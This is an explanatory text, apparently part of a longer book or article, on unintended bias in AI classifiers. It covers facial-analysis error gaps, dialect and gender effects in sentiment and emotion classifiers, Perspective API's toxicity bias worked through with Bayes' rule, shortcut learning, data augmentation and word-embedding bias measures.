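A customer who saw only the last column would not have known how badly the programs did on darker-skinned women. Standard tests did little to reveal the problem, because darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% of the people in one common face dataset and 4.4% in another. A program could have misclassified all of them and still scored over 92%.

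The companies had not disclosed their training data, so the idea that unrepresentative data caused these results was a reasonable inference, although people often cite the results as proof. To check whether poor photographs might explain the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits alone, which were of consistent quality, and found much the same pattern. They also doubted that skin tone was the whole explanation, since Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men. The training data may have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting gender.

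The companies' later improvements support the idea that data was at least part of the problem. As *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts, the three companies updated their products and substantially reduced the gaps. By August 2018, the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon's program, which the original test had not covered, still misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. IBM and Microsoft emphasised the role of training data in their improvements, but they gave too little detail for outsiders to separate the effect of new data from that of other changes.

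### Sentiment accuracy by dialect and gender

Such a test is harder to run on text, because a sentence rarely reveals who wrote it. Srirag and colleagues used location as a substitute. They trained three language models separately on reviews from each country and measured performance with the F1 score, here an accuracy measure out of 100 that gives positive and negative reviews equal weight. When the models only had to distinguish one-star from five-star reviews, they scored 95.0 on Indian reviews and 93.5 on American ones. When they had to distinguish two-star from four-star reviews, the score fell by 7.0 points on American reviews and by 19.4 points, to 75.6, on Indian ones. A developer who kept only the one-star and five-star reviews to get clean labels would have seen slightly higher scores on Indian English than on American English, and scores only about two points lower than on British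 and Australian English.

Dialect may not explain the whole gap. Only about 15% of the Indian reviews in the harder test were negative, compared with 32% of the American ones, and models tend to do worse on classes they have rarely seen. *BESSTIE* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, also found lower performance on Indian English and attributed it to the variety's larger number of dialect features and to writers who switch between languages. Outside sentiment analysis, *Trans-EnV* converted six standard tests into 38 varieties of English and found that the accuracy of seven large language models fell by as much as 46.3%.

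In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) studied African American Vernacular English, a dialect they say training data often excludes. They collected emotion labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of which had many features of the dialect. For that half, they used only labels from African American annotators who speak it. Among tweets that contained no anger, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly labeled 60% of the dialect tweets as angry, compared with 25% of the other tweets.

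GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, made far fewer mistakes of this kind, but its false positive rate for anger was still 2.8 times as high for the dialect. It also missed joy four times as often. Latimer, a related model with extra training on oral histories and community publications, did only slightly better, with ratios of 2.6 for anger and 3.5 for joy. More representative text therefore seems to help a little, at least in the amount Latimer received.

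Dorn and colleagues also found that features of the dialect involving profanity influenced the models' labels more than the African American annotators' labels. The models appear to treat swearing as a sign of anger even where speakers of the dialect do not, which looks like the same problem as with "sick". The exact figures are uncertain, because only three annotators spoke the dialect. A different panel labelled the remaining tweets, so differences between the two panels' standards could explain some of the gap.

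*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, used 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a website where people share their feelings and tag each post with their own mood. In all 18 planned comparisons of positive and negative sentiment, classifiers mistook positive for negative, or the reverse, more often in men's posts than in women's. Nine large language models, which the researchers added later, showed the same pattern. This agrees with the older finding that sentiment models were more accurate on women's hotel and restaurant reviews than on men's. These results differ from what one might expect from sampling alone, since women are often underrepresented in training data.

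A shortage of men's writing can hardly be the whole explanation, because the dictionary tools, which score texts using ready-made word lists, had the same weakness. Human readers in a separate experiment also did worse with men's writing, misidentifying the emotion described 27.8% of the time for male writers and 23.6% for female writers. Smirnov and colleagues did not establish whether men put their feelings into words less clearly or the annotators who supply the labels are worse at reading them.

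A gap like this can mislead anyone who compares groups, whatever its cause. Suppose a classifier detects 60% of women's happy posts and 54% of men's. If a forum of women and a forum of men are equally happy, the women's forum will appear 11% happier. Smirnov and colleagues calculate that the false difference would exceed 10% for almost half of their combinations of classifier and mood, and could reach 50%. For comparison, they cite research that measured a 20% rise in anxiety on social media after a prime minister's election in Spain. A change in the share of men posting could therefore be mistaken for a change in the public mood.

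## How word counts turn a neutral word into a negative signal

A classifier can learn a false rule even when every label in its training set is correct. The best-documented case is Perspective API, the toxicity scoring service that Jigsaw launched in 2017 and plans to close on 31 December 2026. A website sends Perspective a comment and gets back a score from 0 to 1, often quoted as a percentage. Early users included *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*.

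### Perspective's early mistakes

Jigsaw put a public demo of Perspective online, and by August 2017 people were finding scores that made little sense. Robyn Speer collected several in *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* (2017), a post on the ConceptNet blog. "Hello, my name is Emily" scored 4%, while "Hello, my name is Shaniqua" scored 21%. A suggestion to get Italian food scored 9%, and a suggestion to get Mexican food scored 29%. "Christianity is a major world religion" scored 37%, and the same sentence about Islam scored 66%.

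The following month, Engadget's *Google's comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) reported that Perspective gave "I am a gay black woman" a score of 87% and "I am a man" a very low one. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, had tried a range of self-descriptions, including some that mentioned disabilities, and "I am a woman who is deaf" scored highest. But Perspective also gave 95% to "People will die if they kill Obamacare", which is a strong opinion about health policy, not abuse. Because Perspective tended to flag harmless comments in general, Speer's pairs of sentences are better evidence of bias than any single high score.

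In April 2018, after hearing from the Perspective team, Speer corrected her assumption that Perspective was built on word2vec, a widely used set of word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words, learned from the words that appear near them). She still thought that Perspective had learned the same biases. The team also told her that names like DeShawn scored higher only because they were missing from the model's vocabulary, while typical white American names were in it.

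That explanation is plausible. Models of this kind often replace every unknown word with the same placeholder, and if the placeholder mostly stood for misspelt insults during training, it would raise the score of any sentence containing an unusual name. The team may well have been right that the effect was not specific to these names. The result is still unintended bias, because a person's name should not affect the score of a greeting.

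*Google’s Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017), a Fortune article, cites an anonymous person familiar with Jigsaw who said that phrases like "I am a gay black woman" scored high because comments containing such words were likely to also contain swearing or other offensive language. A missing vocabulary entry cannot explain the scores for a word as common as "gay".

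### Correct labels and a false rule

Jigsaw's team had tried to prevent this kind of problem. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a page of training material for developers, the team checked the labels people had given the training comments and was satisfied with them. After users complained, a second check found that most comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were labeled "toxic". These labels were also correct, because the comments were abusive, but there were too few harmless comments with the same words to show that the words themselves were neutral.

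More accurate annotators would not have prevented this bias. *Unintended Bias in Machine Learning*, a page by Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, describes a hypothetical case in which raters' judgements perfectly match those of the wider population. If every comment they see that mentions sexuality happens to be a personal attack, they will correctly label all of those comments as toxic, and the model will probably treat any discussion of sexuality as toxic.

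In a training set of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, Dixon and colleagues reported that the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments.

A classifier needs to know something slightly different, namely how likely a comment is to be toxic if it contains "gay". Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay")

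The only missing number is the share of all comments that are toxic, which was 9.6% in the test set that Dixon and colleagues held back from the same data. If the training set had the same share, then 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or about 58%, of its comments containing "gay" were toxic. That is about 370 toxic comments and 270 harmless ones, out of 640.

A word's likelihood ratio is its frequency in toxic comments divided by its frequency in harmless ones. "Gay" appeared in about 3% of the toxic comments and 0.23% of the harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio is about 13. A classifier like the small film review analyser described earlier multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by this number whenever the word appears. Most classifiers use the logarithm of the odds, so that they can add about 2.55 instead of multiplying by 13. The 2.55 is the word's log-odds weight, which should be about zero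 for a neutral word.

The same calculation for some of the other words that Dixon and colleagues counted gives these results:

| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Toxic share of comments with the word | Likelihood ratio | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% | 13 | 2.55 |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% | 8.7 | 2.16 |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% | 5.9 | 1.77 |
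| lesbian | 0.1% | 0.04% | 24% | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% | 2.2 | 0.81 |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% | 1.2 | 0.17 |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% | 0.6 | -0.44 |

The last three columns are approximate because the published percentages appear to be rounded to one significant figure. The true toxic share for "gay" could be between about 44% and 75%, and the shares for "homosexual" and "gay" could be closer together than they look. The figure for "heterosexual" is based on about 38 comments, two or three of which were toxic. Even so, the rounding error is too small to make "gay" look neutral or give "heterosexual" a clearly positive weight.

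These figures do not quite match Google's account, in which most comments with identity terms were toxic. In the Wikipedia data, that was true of "gay" but not of "Muslim" or "black". Perspective was also trained on other data, including comments from *The New York Times*, so both accounts may be correct. A word becomes a negative signal if the share of comments containing it that are toxic is above the average of 9.6%, even if most of those comments are not toxic. The share for "homosexual" was four times the average.

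*Conversation—AI*, a set of slides by Vasserman, one of Dixon's co-authors at Jigsaw, gives three examples of harmless sentences that a naively trained model scored too high for toxicity. One of them, "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today", scored 0.82. Word counts alone give nearly the same result. The odds that a comment is toxic start at 0.106 to 1, and multiplying by 12.8 for "gay" and 3.0 for "lesbian" gives about 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

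The close match is partly luck, because the calculation treats the other words, such as "film" and "festival", as neutral and counts "gay" and "lesbian" as independent evidence although they often appear together. It also does much worse on the other two examples. "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation" scored 0.52, but the calculation gives only 19% from the counts for "transgender". "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" scored 0.46, compared with 23% from the counts for "Muslim" and "Islam". Something else must have raised these scores, perhaps the word "sexual" in the first sentence or the short length of both sentences.

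### Why a model that reads context can still fail

Dixon and colleagues used a convolutional neural network, which detects patterns in short runs of neighbouring words, rather than a simple word counter. Such a network can learn that "gay" means one thing before "film festival" and another after "you are so". Theirs failed to do so, they argue, because with so little data it had "no error signal" requiring it to make the distinction.

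Learning to tell harmless uses of "gay" from toxic ones would barely reduce the model's errors in training. If the model flags every comment that contains the word, it will be wrong about the 270 harmless ones, which are 0.2% of the training set. Learning the distinction would therefore raise its accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The rule "gay means toxic" is much easier to learn, and it is right about most comments that contain the word.

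The model can also correct some of those 270 errors without learning that "gay" is neutral. Harmless comments on a Wikipedia talk page probably mention sources, edits and sections of the article, and a model can learn that such words make a comment less likely to be toxic. Those words would then lead it to score a discussion of the article on gay marriage correctly. "I am a gay man" contains no such words, so little would offset the weight of "gay".

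Swearing causes a similar problem. If "gay" usually appears beside an obscenity in toxic comments, the obscenity would often be enough to identify them, but nothing in the data forces the model to put all the weight on the obscenity. A model that counts each word separately will give both words their full weight, and many other training methods will split the weight between them. The error shows only when someone uses "gay" without the obscenity, as in a film festival announcement.

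Short comments make this problem worse. Dixon and colleagues found that toxic comments tended to be shorter and that their models were sensitive to length. A short comment also contains fewer other words for the model to use. According to Vasserman, Jigsaw later found that Perspective's bias was worse in short comments, which matters because people usually need only a few words to state their identity.

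The identity terms would be easy to overlook in a list of the words most closely tied to toxicity. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) made such a list for a different collection of comments, and the top ten words were all insults. A developer who looked at it would probably conclude that a model would learn the right associations from the data.

### Do larger models avoid the shortcut?

Researchers call a rule like "gay means toxic" a shortcut. It relies on a spurious correlation, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being the reason for it. Models have become much larger since 2017, but the evidence is mixed on whether models with a better grasp of language treat the word as neutral.

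*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found that pretrained models, which learn from a large amount of general text before learning a specific task, coped better with shortcuts than models that started from nothing. They did better because they could learn a lot from a small number of counterexamples, which are training examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. When counterexamples were scarce, the pretrained models did as badly as the others. For "gay", the counterexamples are the 270 harmless comments. The study does not show whether 270 would be enough, because its tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether two sentences mean the same.

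Making a model larger can even make the problem worse. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that trained networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Very few of the blond people were men, so gender was a useful shortcut. To counteract it, the researchers gave the rare groups extra weight in training, much like the importance weights used to correct a sample. The smallest network still misclassified 25.6% of the group it did worst on. The largest networks misclassified over 60% of theirs, even though they were more accurate on average.

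Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. A large network can memorise the few blond men in the training set, so it can reach zero training error while still using gender to predict everyone else's hair colour. A small network lacks the capacity to memorise them, and the extra weight makes each error on these men add more to the training loss, so it has to learn a feature that also works for men, such as the hair itself.

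Their simulations support this explanation. Large models did worse than small ones on the exceptions when 90% of the examples followed the shortcut, but better when only half did. This led to the odd advice that anyone training a large model should throw away examples from the common groups until all groups are the same size. A large model trained this way on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it.

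Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) reached a more encouraging conclusion in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They studied the common case where a developer does not know which groups to worry about and so gives none of them extra weight. Across several photo datasets and one text dataset, larger models did no worse on rare groups. On two of the datasets, including the text one, larger pretrained models did better.

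The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Sagawa and colleagues also trained models without the extra weight, and these did badly on rare groups whatever their size. Large models did worse than small ones only when the extra weight led the small models to stop using the shortcut. Size alone did not reliably solve the problem in either study.

The results for large language models are also mixed. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) describes tests of several of Meta's Llama models after further training on data with known shortcuts. They relied on shortcuts less than smaller language models did, but did not avoid them entirely. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) did worse than the version with 7 billion on Yelp reviews where writing style was the shortcut. Llama 3 relied less than Llama 2 on some shortcuts and more on others, such as a particular author's style.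 A better model may detect subtler patterns, including some that make its predictions less reliable.

A language model can also pick up a shortcut without further training, from the solved examples that developers often put in the prompt. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models did worse, includes a test that asks whether someone was right to take a bet. The examples in the prompt were all correct, but in each one a good bet had won or a bad bet had lost, so the outcome always matched the answer. Small models answered more or less at random. Larger models relied on this pattern and consistently got the question wrong when a good bet lost. A developer who illustrates toxicity with five comments that all mention gay people might create a similar problem, although the betting test did not involve identity terms.

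Ravuru and Srivastava provide more direct evidence about toxicity. They trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on about 269,000 comments from a commenting platform called Civil Comments, then measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight identities. BERT classified 93% of comments correctly overall, but only 59% in its worst group. RoBERTa, which had more extensive pretraining, classified only 56% correctly in its worst group, even though it had been much less prone to shortcuts than BERT in a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

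The worst group behind these low scores could consist of harmless comments that the models flagged or toxic comments that they missed. To test whether the models were using identity words at all, Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model edit comments to remove a suspicious feature while preserving the meaning. Six of the ten features they tested involved identity terms, and removing the features changed both models' predictions in the expected direction. Many edits removed several features at once, so the size of the change overstates the effect of any one word.

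The same method found no shortcuts in two collections of film reviews. The words most closely tied to positive and negative labels were mostly opinion words, which a sentiment analyser is supposed to use. This is reassuring for ordinary film reviews, but it provides little evidence about identity terms, which seldom appear in them.

### Adding the missing harmless comments

If the shortage of harmless examples causes the bias, adding harmless examples should reduce it. Dixon and colleagues tested this with passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most affected identity terms. They assumed that published articles would not be toxic, and when people labeled 1,000 of the passages, 99.5% were harmless. They added 4,620 passages to the training set, enlarging it by less than 4%.

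Using the figures above, lowering the toxic share for "gay" to the average of 9.6% means adding harmless passages until the word is as common in the whole training set as it is in toxic comments. This takes 127,820 × (0.03 - 0.005), or about 3,200 passages. The same calculation gives about 770 more for "homosexual" and 310 for "queer". Together, the three words account for roughly 4,300 of the 4,620 passages, so the published figures are consistent, at least within rounding.

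Dixon and colleagues also matched the passages to the lengths of the comments. Suppose that 300 of the 640 comments with "gay" were short and that 270 of those were toxic. Adding 3,200 long passages would bring the toxic share for the word down to the average, but 90% of the short comments with "gay" would still be toxic. A length-sensitive model could learn that the word is harmless in an encyclopaedia article but abusive in a one-line comment. According to Conversation AI's *Unintended Bias Analysis*, the documentation for the project's code, the team avoided this by calculating the shortfall separately for each word in each length range.

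An improvement could also have come from having more data, whatever it contained, or from the model learning from well-edited prose what harmless writing looks like. Dixon and colleagues therefore trained a control model with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles, roughly the same length as the others. They trained each of the three models ten times because results vary a little between runs.

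They measured the models' overall quality by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

To measure bias, they used a template test with 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. "I am a [group] person, ask me anything" is one of the harmless templates, and "I hate all [group]" is one of the toxic ones. They worked out the false positive rate for each identity term and compared it with the rate for all the terms together. The false positive equality difference is the sum of the gaps:

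Σ |FPR - FPR(t)|

Here FPR is the overall false positive rate, FPR(t) is the rate for sentences with the term t, and the sum runs over all the terms. The result is zero if the false positive rate is the same for every term. The false negative equality difference applies the same formula to false negatives, the toxic sentences that the model misses. Both measures need a threshold, and the researchers chose the one at which the two kinds of error were equally common on ordinary comments.

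| Measure | Original data | With random passages | With identity term passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on the template test | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Equality difference for false positives | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Equality difference for false negatives | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

The passages with identity terms reduced the false positive equality difference by 29% and had almost no effect on accuracy for ordinary comments. The random passages did not reduce the difference. The passages with identity terms also slightly reduced the false negative equality difference, so they did not make the model miss abuse more unevenly.

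The equality differences are too large to describe a single model. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports that the test used 50 identity terms. Two rates can differ by at most 1, so the sum for one model cannot exceed 50. Because the terms appear equally often, the real maximum is 25, reached when the false positive rate is zero for half of the terms and 100% for the rest. The published figures are therefore presumably totals over the ten training runs. Google's *Conversation AI's Pinned AUC Unintended Model Bias Demo* (2018), a program by the same researchers, also combines several training runs into one figure for a related measure.

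If the inference is correct, dividing by ten runs and 50 terms gives the average gap between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate. With the original data, that gap was about 15 percentage points. With the added passages, it fell to about 11 points, a clear improvement, but most of the unevenness remained.

The experiment is good evidence that the shortage of harmless examples caused part of the bias. The original comments and their labels were the same in all three training sets, and the two enlarged sets differed only in which passages the researchers added. The same shortage may also explain the remaining bias. Article prose is a poor substitute for conversation, because a model could learn that "gay" is harmless in a sentence about a nineteenth-century novelist without learning much about "I am gay". The researchers also added passages only for the most affected terms, so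 some imbalance probably remained for the others.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, controlled the pairing of words and labels more directly. Klein trained simple classifiers called probes to read sentiment from the internal calculations of two language models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. About two-thirds of Amazon reviews, positive and negative alike, refer to the writer with words like "I" and "my". Klein selected the training reviews so that these words appeared in 90% of the negative ones and 10% of the positive ones.

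The probes learned to treat "I" and "my" as negative. In the probes that matched the best accuracy, adding or removing a reference to the writer moved the score by 6% to 25% of the gap between a typical positive review and a typical negative one. The effect almost disappeared when the words were equally common in positive and negative training reviews. A skewed training set was enough to give "I" a negative weight, even though few words are as neutral and the language models had presumably seen it millions of times in every kind of text.

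Klein got similar results for toxicity. When 90% of the toxic training comments and 10% of the harmless ones mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people, the most accurate probes tended to rate harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments about anything else. Replacing the identity terms with "Christian" or "straight" changed the score by 24% to 50% of the gap between toxic and harmless comments. With balanced training data, it changed the score by only 4% to 8% of the gap.

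These last figures are less reliable than the ones for "I" and "my". Changing the group in a real comment often changes what the comment claims, as in a sentence about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple. Klein had to discard most of the altered comments for this reason. The pairing was also artificial, although not extreme. A feature that appears in 90% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones has a likelihood ratio of 9, compared with 13 for "gay" in the Wikipedia data.

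Jigsaw later used the added passages, together with other methods, in Perspective. Borkan and colleagues compared the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model on the template test. On a measure of bias where 1 is ideal, the score for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.96 and for "homosexual" from 0.85 to 0.98. Vasserman describes the results on real comments as mixed, with bias in short comments reduced but still present.

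## How word embeddings and pretraining spread sentiment to unlabelled words

In the Wikipedia data, "gay" got its weight from labelled comments that contained the word. But an analyser can also give a low score to a word that appears in none of its labelled examples. This happens when a program learns from unlabelled text which words are alike, then extends the labels of some words to similar words.

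Developers build analysers this way because labels are scarce. A sentiment lexicon, a list of words that people have marked as positive or negative, may have only a few thousand entries, and many short texts contain none of them, which leaves an analyser that only counts those words with nothing to count. With word embeddings, developers can use the same labels to score almost any word on the web, including names, nationalities and religions.

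### Scores from neighbouring words

GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings from Stanford, gives each word a vector of 300 numbers. These vectors compress counts of which words occur close together in a huge collection of web pages, so words with similar neighbours get similar vectors. "Excellent" and "superb" have similar vectors because people use them in the same kinds of sentence.

In a simplified example, each word's vector has only two numbers, the first for how often the word appears near talk of crime and the second for how often it appears near talk of food. (The numbers in real vectors have no such simple meanings.) "Illegal" might be (0.9, 0) and "delicious" (0, 0.9). From the labels of these two words, a classifier might learn a weight of -4 for the first number and +4 for the second. Although nobody labelled "Italian" or "Mexican", the classifier would then score "Italian",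 at (0.1, 0.8), as -0.4 + 3.2 = 2.8 and "Mexican", at (0.5, 0.7), as -2 + 2.8 = 0.8.

Robyn Speer, who develops ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge, ran into this problem with real reviews. An analyser she had built from word embeddings ranked Mexican restaurants lower than their star ratings or the text of their reviews justified. She explained on the ConceptNet blog in April 2017 that people on the web disproportionately use "Mexican" along with "illegal", particularly when they write about immigration. The analyser therefore treated the two words as similar, so writing about immigration lowered the restaurants' scores.

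### Speer's tutorial

In July 2017, Speer published *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, a tutorial that builds such an analyser from standard parts. It starts with GloVe vectors for 1.9 million words and takes its labels from a well-known lexicon. Some of the lexicon's labels are debatable. "Ambitious" is positive and "audacious" is negative, and "refund" is positive although people usually ask for one when something has gone wrong.

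Speer trained a logistic classifier on 90% of the lexicon's words and held back the rest for testing. The classifier learns one weight for each of the 300 numbers in a vector. Its score for a word w with the vector v is

score(w) = ln(P(positive | w) / P(negative | w)) = a · v + b

Here a is the list of weights, a · v is the weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, and b is a constant. The score is a log-odds, so it can fall outside the range -1 to +1, and zero means the classifier gives positive and negative equal probability. The classifier got 95% of the held-back words right. Among them, "easygoing" scored 8.7, "taxing" 0.5 and "totalitarian" -10.9.

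To score a text, the program takes the average of its words' scores:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| "this example is pretty cool" | 3.89 |
| "this example is okay" | 2.80 |
| "meh, this example sucks" | -1.18 |
| "Let's go get Italian food" | 2.04 |
| "Let's go get Chinese food" | 1.41 |
| "Let's go get Mexican food" | 0.39 |
| "My name is Emily" | 2.23 |
| "My name is Heather" | 1.40 |
| "My name is Yvette" | 0.98 |
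| "My name is Shaniqua" | -0.47 |

Neutral sentences often score above zero in this system, so only the differences between scores matter. Replacing "Italian" with "Mexican" lowers the score by 1.65, which is more than the drop from "pretty cool" to "okay".

Averaging the word scores in a sentence makes the differences between individual words look smaller. The program splits "Let's go get Italian food" into six pieces, because it cuts "Let's" in two. If changing one word moves the average of six by 1.65, that word's own score must have changed by about 9.9. This is the same as the gap between "world-famous" and "imaginary" in Speer's test words. The gap between "Emily" and "Shaniqua" is larger, at about 10.8.

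Replacing "Italian" with "Mexican" once in a 200-word review would lower the average by only about 0.05. But nearly every review of a Mexican restaurant will use the word, and some may use it several times. Small errors in the same direction do not cancel out when someone ranks restaurants by their average score, which explains how Speer could notice the problem in full-length reviews.

One reader on Hacker News, a technology forum, objected that this design makes the problem as bad as possible. The program trains the classifier only on emotional words, then uses it to score people's names. With no neutral examples, the classifier has to place every word somewhere between "good" and "bad". Speer had anticipated this and tried adding 800 neutral words as a third class, with a strong weight on predicting neutral. She reports that the results were "not much different", but gives no figures and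 does not list the words. If they were mostly words like "table" and "Tuesday", they may have taught the classifier little about names.

Speer took the method from a published research paper, where it illustrated a well-known way to use word vectors. The design is crude, since an average of word scores cannot account for the negation in "not happy", and other critics told Speer that nobody serious builds analysers like this. One of the forum's readers replied that such methods are common in real-world machine learning.

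### The word-embedding association test

Speer's scores depend on the lexicon and the classifier as well as the vectors. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, *Science*, April 2017) presents a test that needs no classifier. It adapts the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment in which people sort words into paired categories. People sort faster when the paired categories seem to belong together, such as flowers and pleasant words, than when they don't, such as insects and pleasant words.

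Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction time with cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 for the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. For a word w, a set A of pleasant words and a set B of unpleasant words, the association is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A - mean of cos(w, b) over B

If a name has an average similarity of 0.20 to the pleasant words and 0.12 to the unpleasant ones, its association is 0.08. The test then compares two sets of words, X and Y, such as two sets of names:

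d = (mean of s(x, A, B) over X - mean of s(y, A, B) over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y

The result, d, is the effect size. When the two sets are the same size, d can be at most 2, which it reaches when all the words in X have the same association and all the words in Y share a different one. To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers also calculated how often randomly dividing the words into two sets would produce a gap at least as large.

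| Comparison, with the pleasanter set first | d in people | d in GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments and weapons | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American and African American names | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Young and old people's names | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because one describes differences between reaction times and the other differences between words, but the important result is that their directions agree. The researchers reproduced every human association they tested, and got similar results with word2vec vectors, which were trained on Google News articles instead of web pages. For the two sets of names, an effect size of 1.41 means that the difference between the groups accounts for about half of the variation in pleasantness between individual names.

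In a 2016 draft of the paper, Caliskan and colleagues noted that if a sentiment analysis tool scores each word by its closeness to positive and negative words and adds up the scores, replacing a European American name with an African American one will lower a film review's score. They called this tool a "straw man", but the tool in Speer's tutorial was very similar, and the 2018 test of 219 real sentiment systems found differences in scores by name.

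The vectors also contain accurate information. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the association with female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in those jobs in the United States. But the association between "Shaniqua" and unpleasantness doesn't reflect any comparable fact about the name.

*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticises studies of this type for using short word lists and often omitting neutral words as a control. The criticism is fair for the name test, which used 32 names per group. Without neutral words, d cannot show whether one group's names are unusually close to pleasant words, the other's are unusually close to unpleasant words, or both.

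### Negative sentiment across many groups

The association test compares two groups at a time. To compare many at once, Sweeney and Najafian, in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings* (2019), went back to a classifier. They trained one on the same lexicon as Speer and used it to estimate the probability that each identity term is a negative word. They then divided each probability by the total for all the terms, which gives every term a share P of the negative sentiment. For t terms, the measure is

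RNSB = Σ P × ln(P × t)

Relative negative sentiment bias (RNSB) is zero when all the terms have equal shares of the negative sentiment, and rises as that sentiment concentrates on a few of them. If an analyser gives three religions a 10% probability of being negative and a fourth 70%, the shares are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, and the RNSB is about 0.45.

The measure does not reflect the overall level of negativity. Probabilities of 1%, 1%, 1% and 7% also give 0.45, although a customer would never see any of those words rated negative. If the analyser gave all four religions a 90% probability of being negative, the RNSB would be zero. A low value therefore means that the vectors produce similar probabilities for each group, but those probabilities may all be high.

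### Is there a trade-off with accuracy?

Speer and the two MIT researchers compared the same three families of vectors: GloVe, word2vec and Speer's own ConceptNet Numberbatch. Since April 2017, Numberbatch has included a debiasing step that adjusts the vectors to weaken certain stereotypes.

Speer scored names from four lists: typically white, Black, Hispanic, and Arab or Muslim. She measured the differences with an F-statistic, which divides the variation between the groups by the variation within them. If the groups did not really differ, F would be around 1.

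| Vectors | Accuracy on held-back words | F for names | RNSB for national origin | RNSB for religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 95.0% | 13.0 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| word2vec | 94.3% | 15.6 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Numberbatch | 97.5% | 3.8 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

With GloVe, group membership accounted for 21% of the variation in sentiment scores among the 153 names that had vectors. A Hacker News reader pointed out that scores varied much more within groups than between them, so people should worry more about having the wrong name than about belonging to the wrong group. That is true for any one person, but if a company compared customers' average scores by region or branch, the individual differences would largely cancel out and the difference between groups would remain.

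GloVe was the most biased on nationalities and religions, while word2vec was slightly more biased on names. Developers can therefore rank two sets of vectors by bias only for a particular list of words. Training on edited news articles also did not guarantee neutral vectors.

Numberbatch was the least biased and most accurate of the word vectors Speer compared, and she concluded that "there is no trade-off." She suggested that data can even be better because it is less racist. Her comparison cannot show that reducing bias improved accuracy, because Numberbatch differs from the other vectors in more than debiasing.

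Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, explain how they built an earlier version. They started with both word2vec and GloVe and adjusted the vectors using ConceptNet, which records facts such as "a net is used for catching fish". The adjustment, called retrofitting, minimises

Σ over i of [α × |q(i) - q̂(i)|² + Σ over neighbours j of β × |q(i) - q(j)|²]

Here q̂(i) is a word's original vector and q(i) is its new one. The first term keeps the new vector close to the original, and the second pulls it towards the vectors of words that ConceptNet links to it. The weights α and β set the balance between the two. Even without a debiasing step, this version did better than word2vec and GloVe at measuring how closely words are related. The extra knowledge from ConceptNet could explain the higher accuracy in the tutorial.

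Retrofitting may also have reduced the bias. If ConceptNet links "Mexican" and "Italian" to many of the same words, retrofitting pulls their vectors closer together before any debiasing. Sweeney and Najafian attribute Numberbatch's fairness to its mixture of curated sources, not to the debiasing step.

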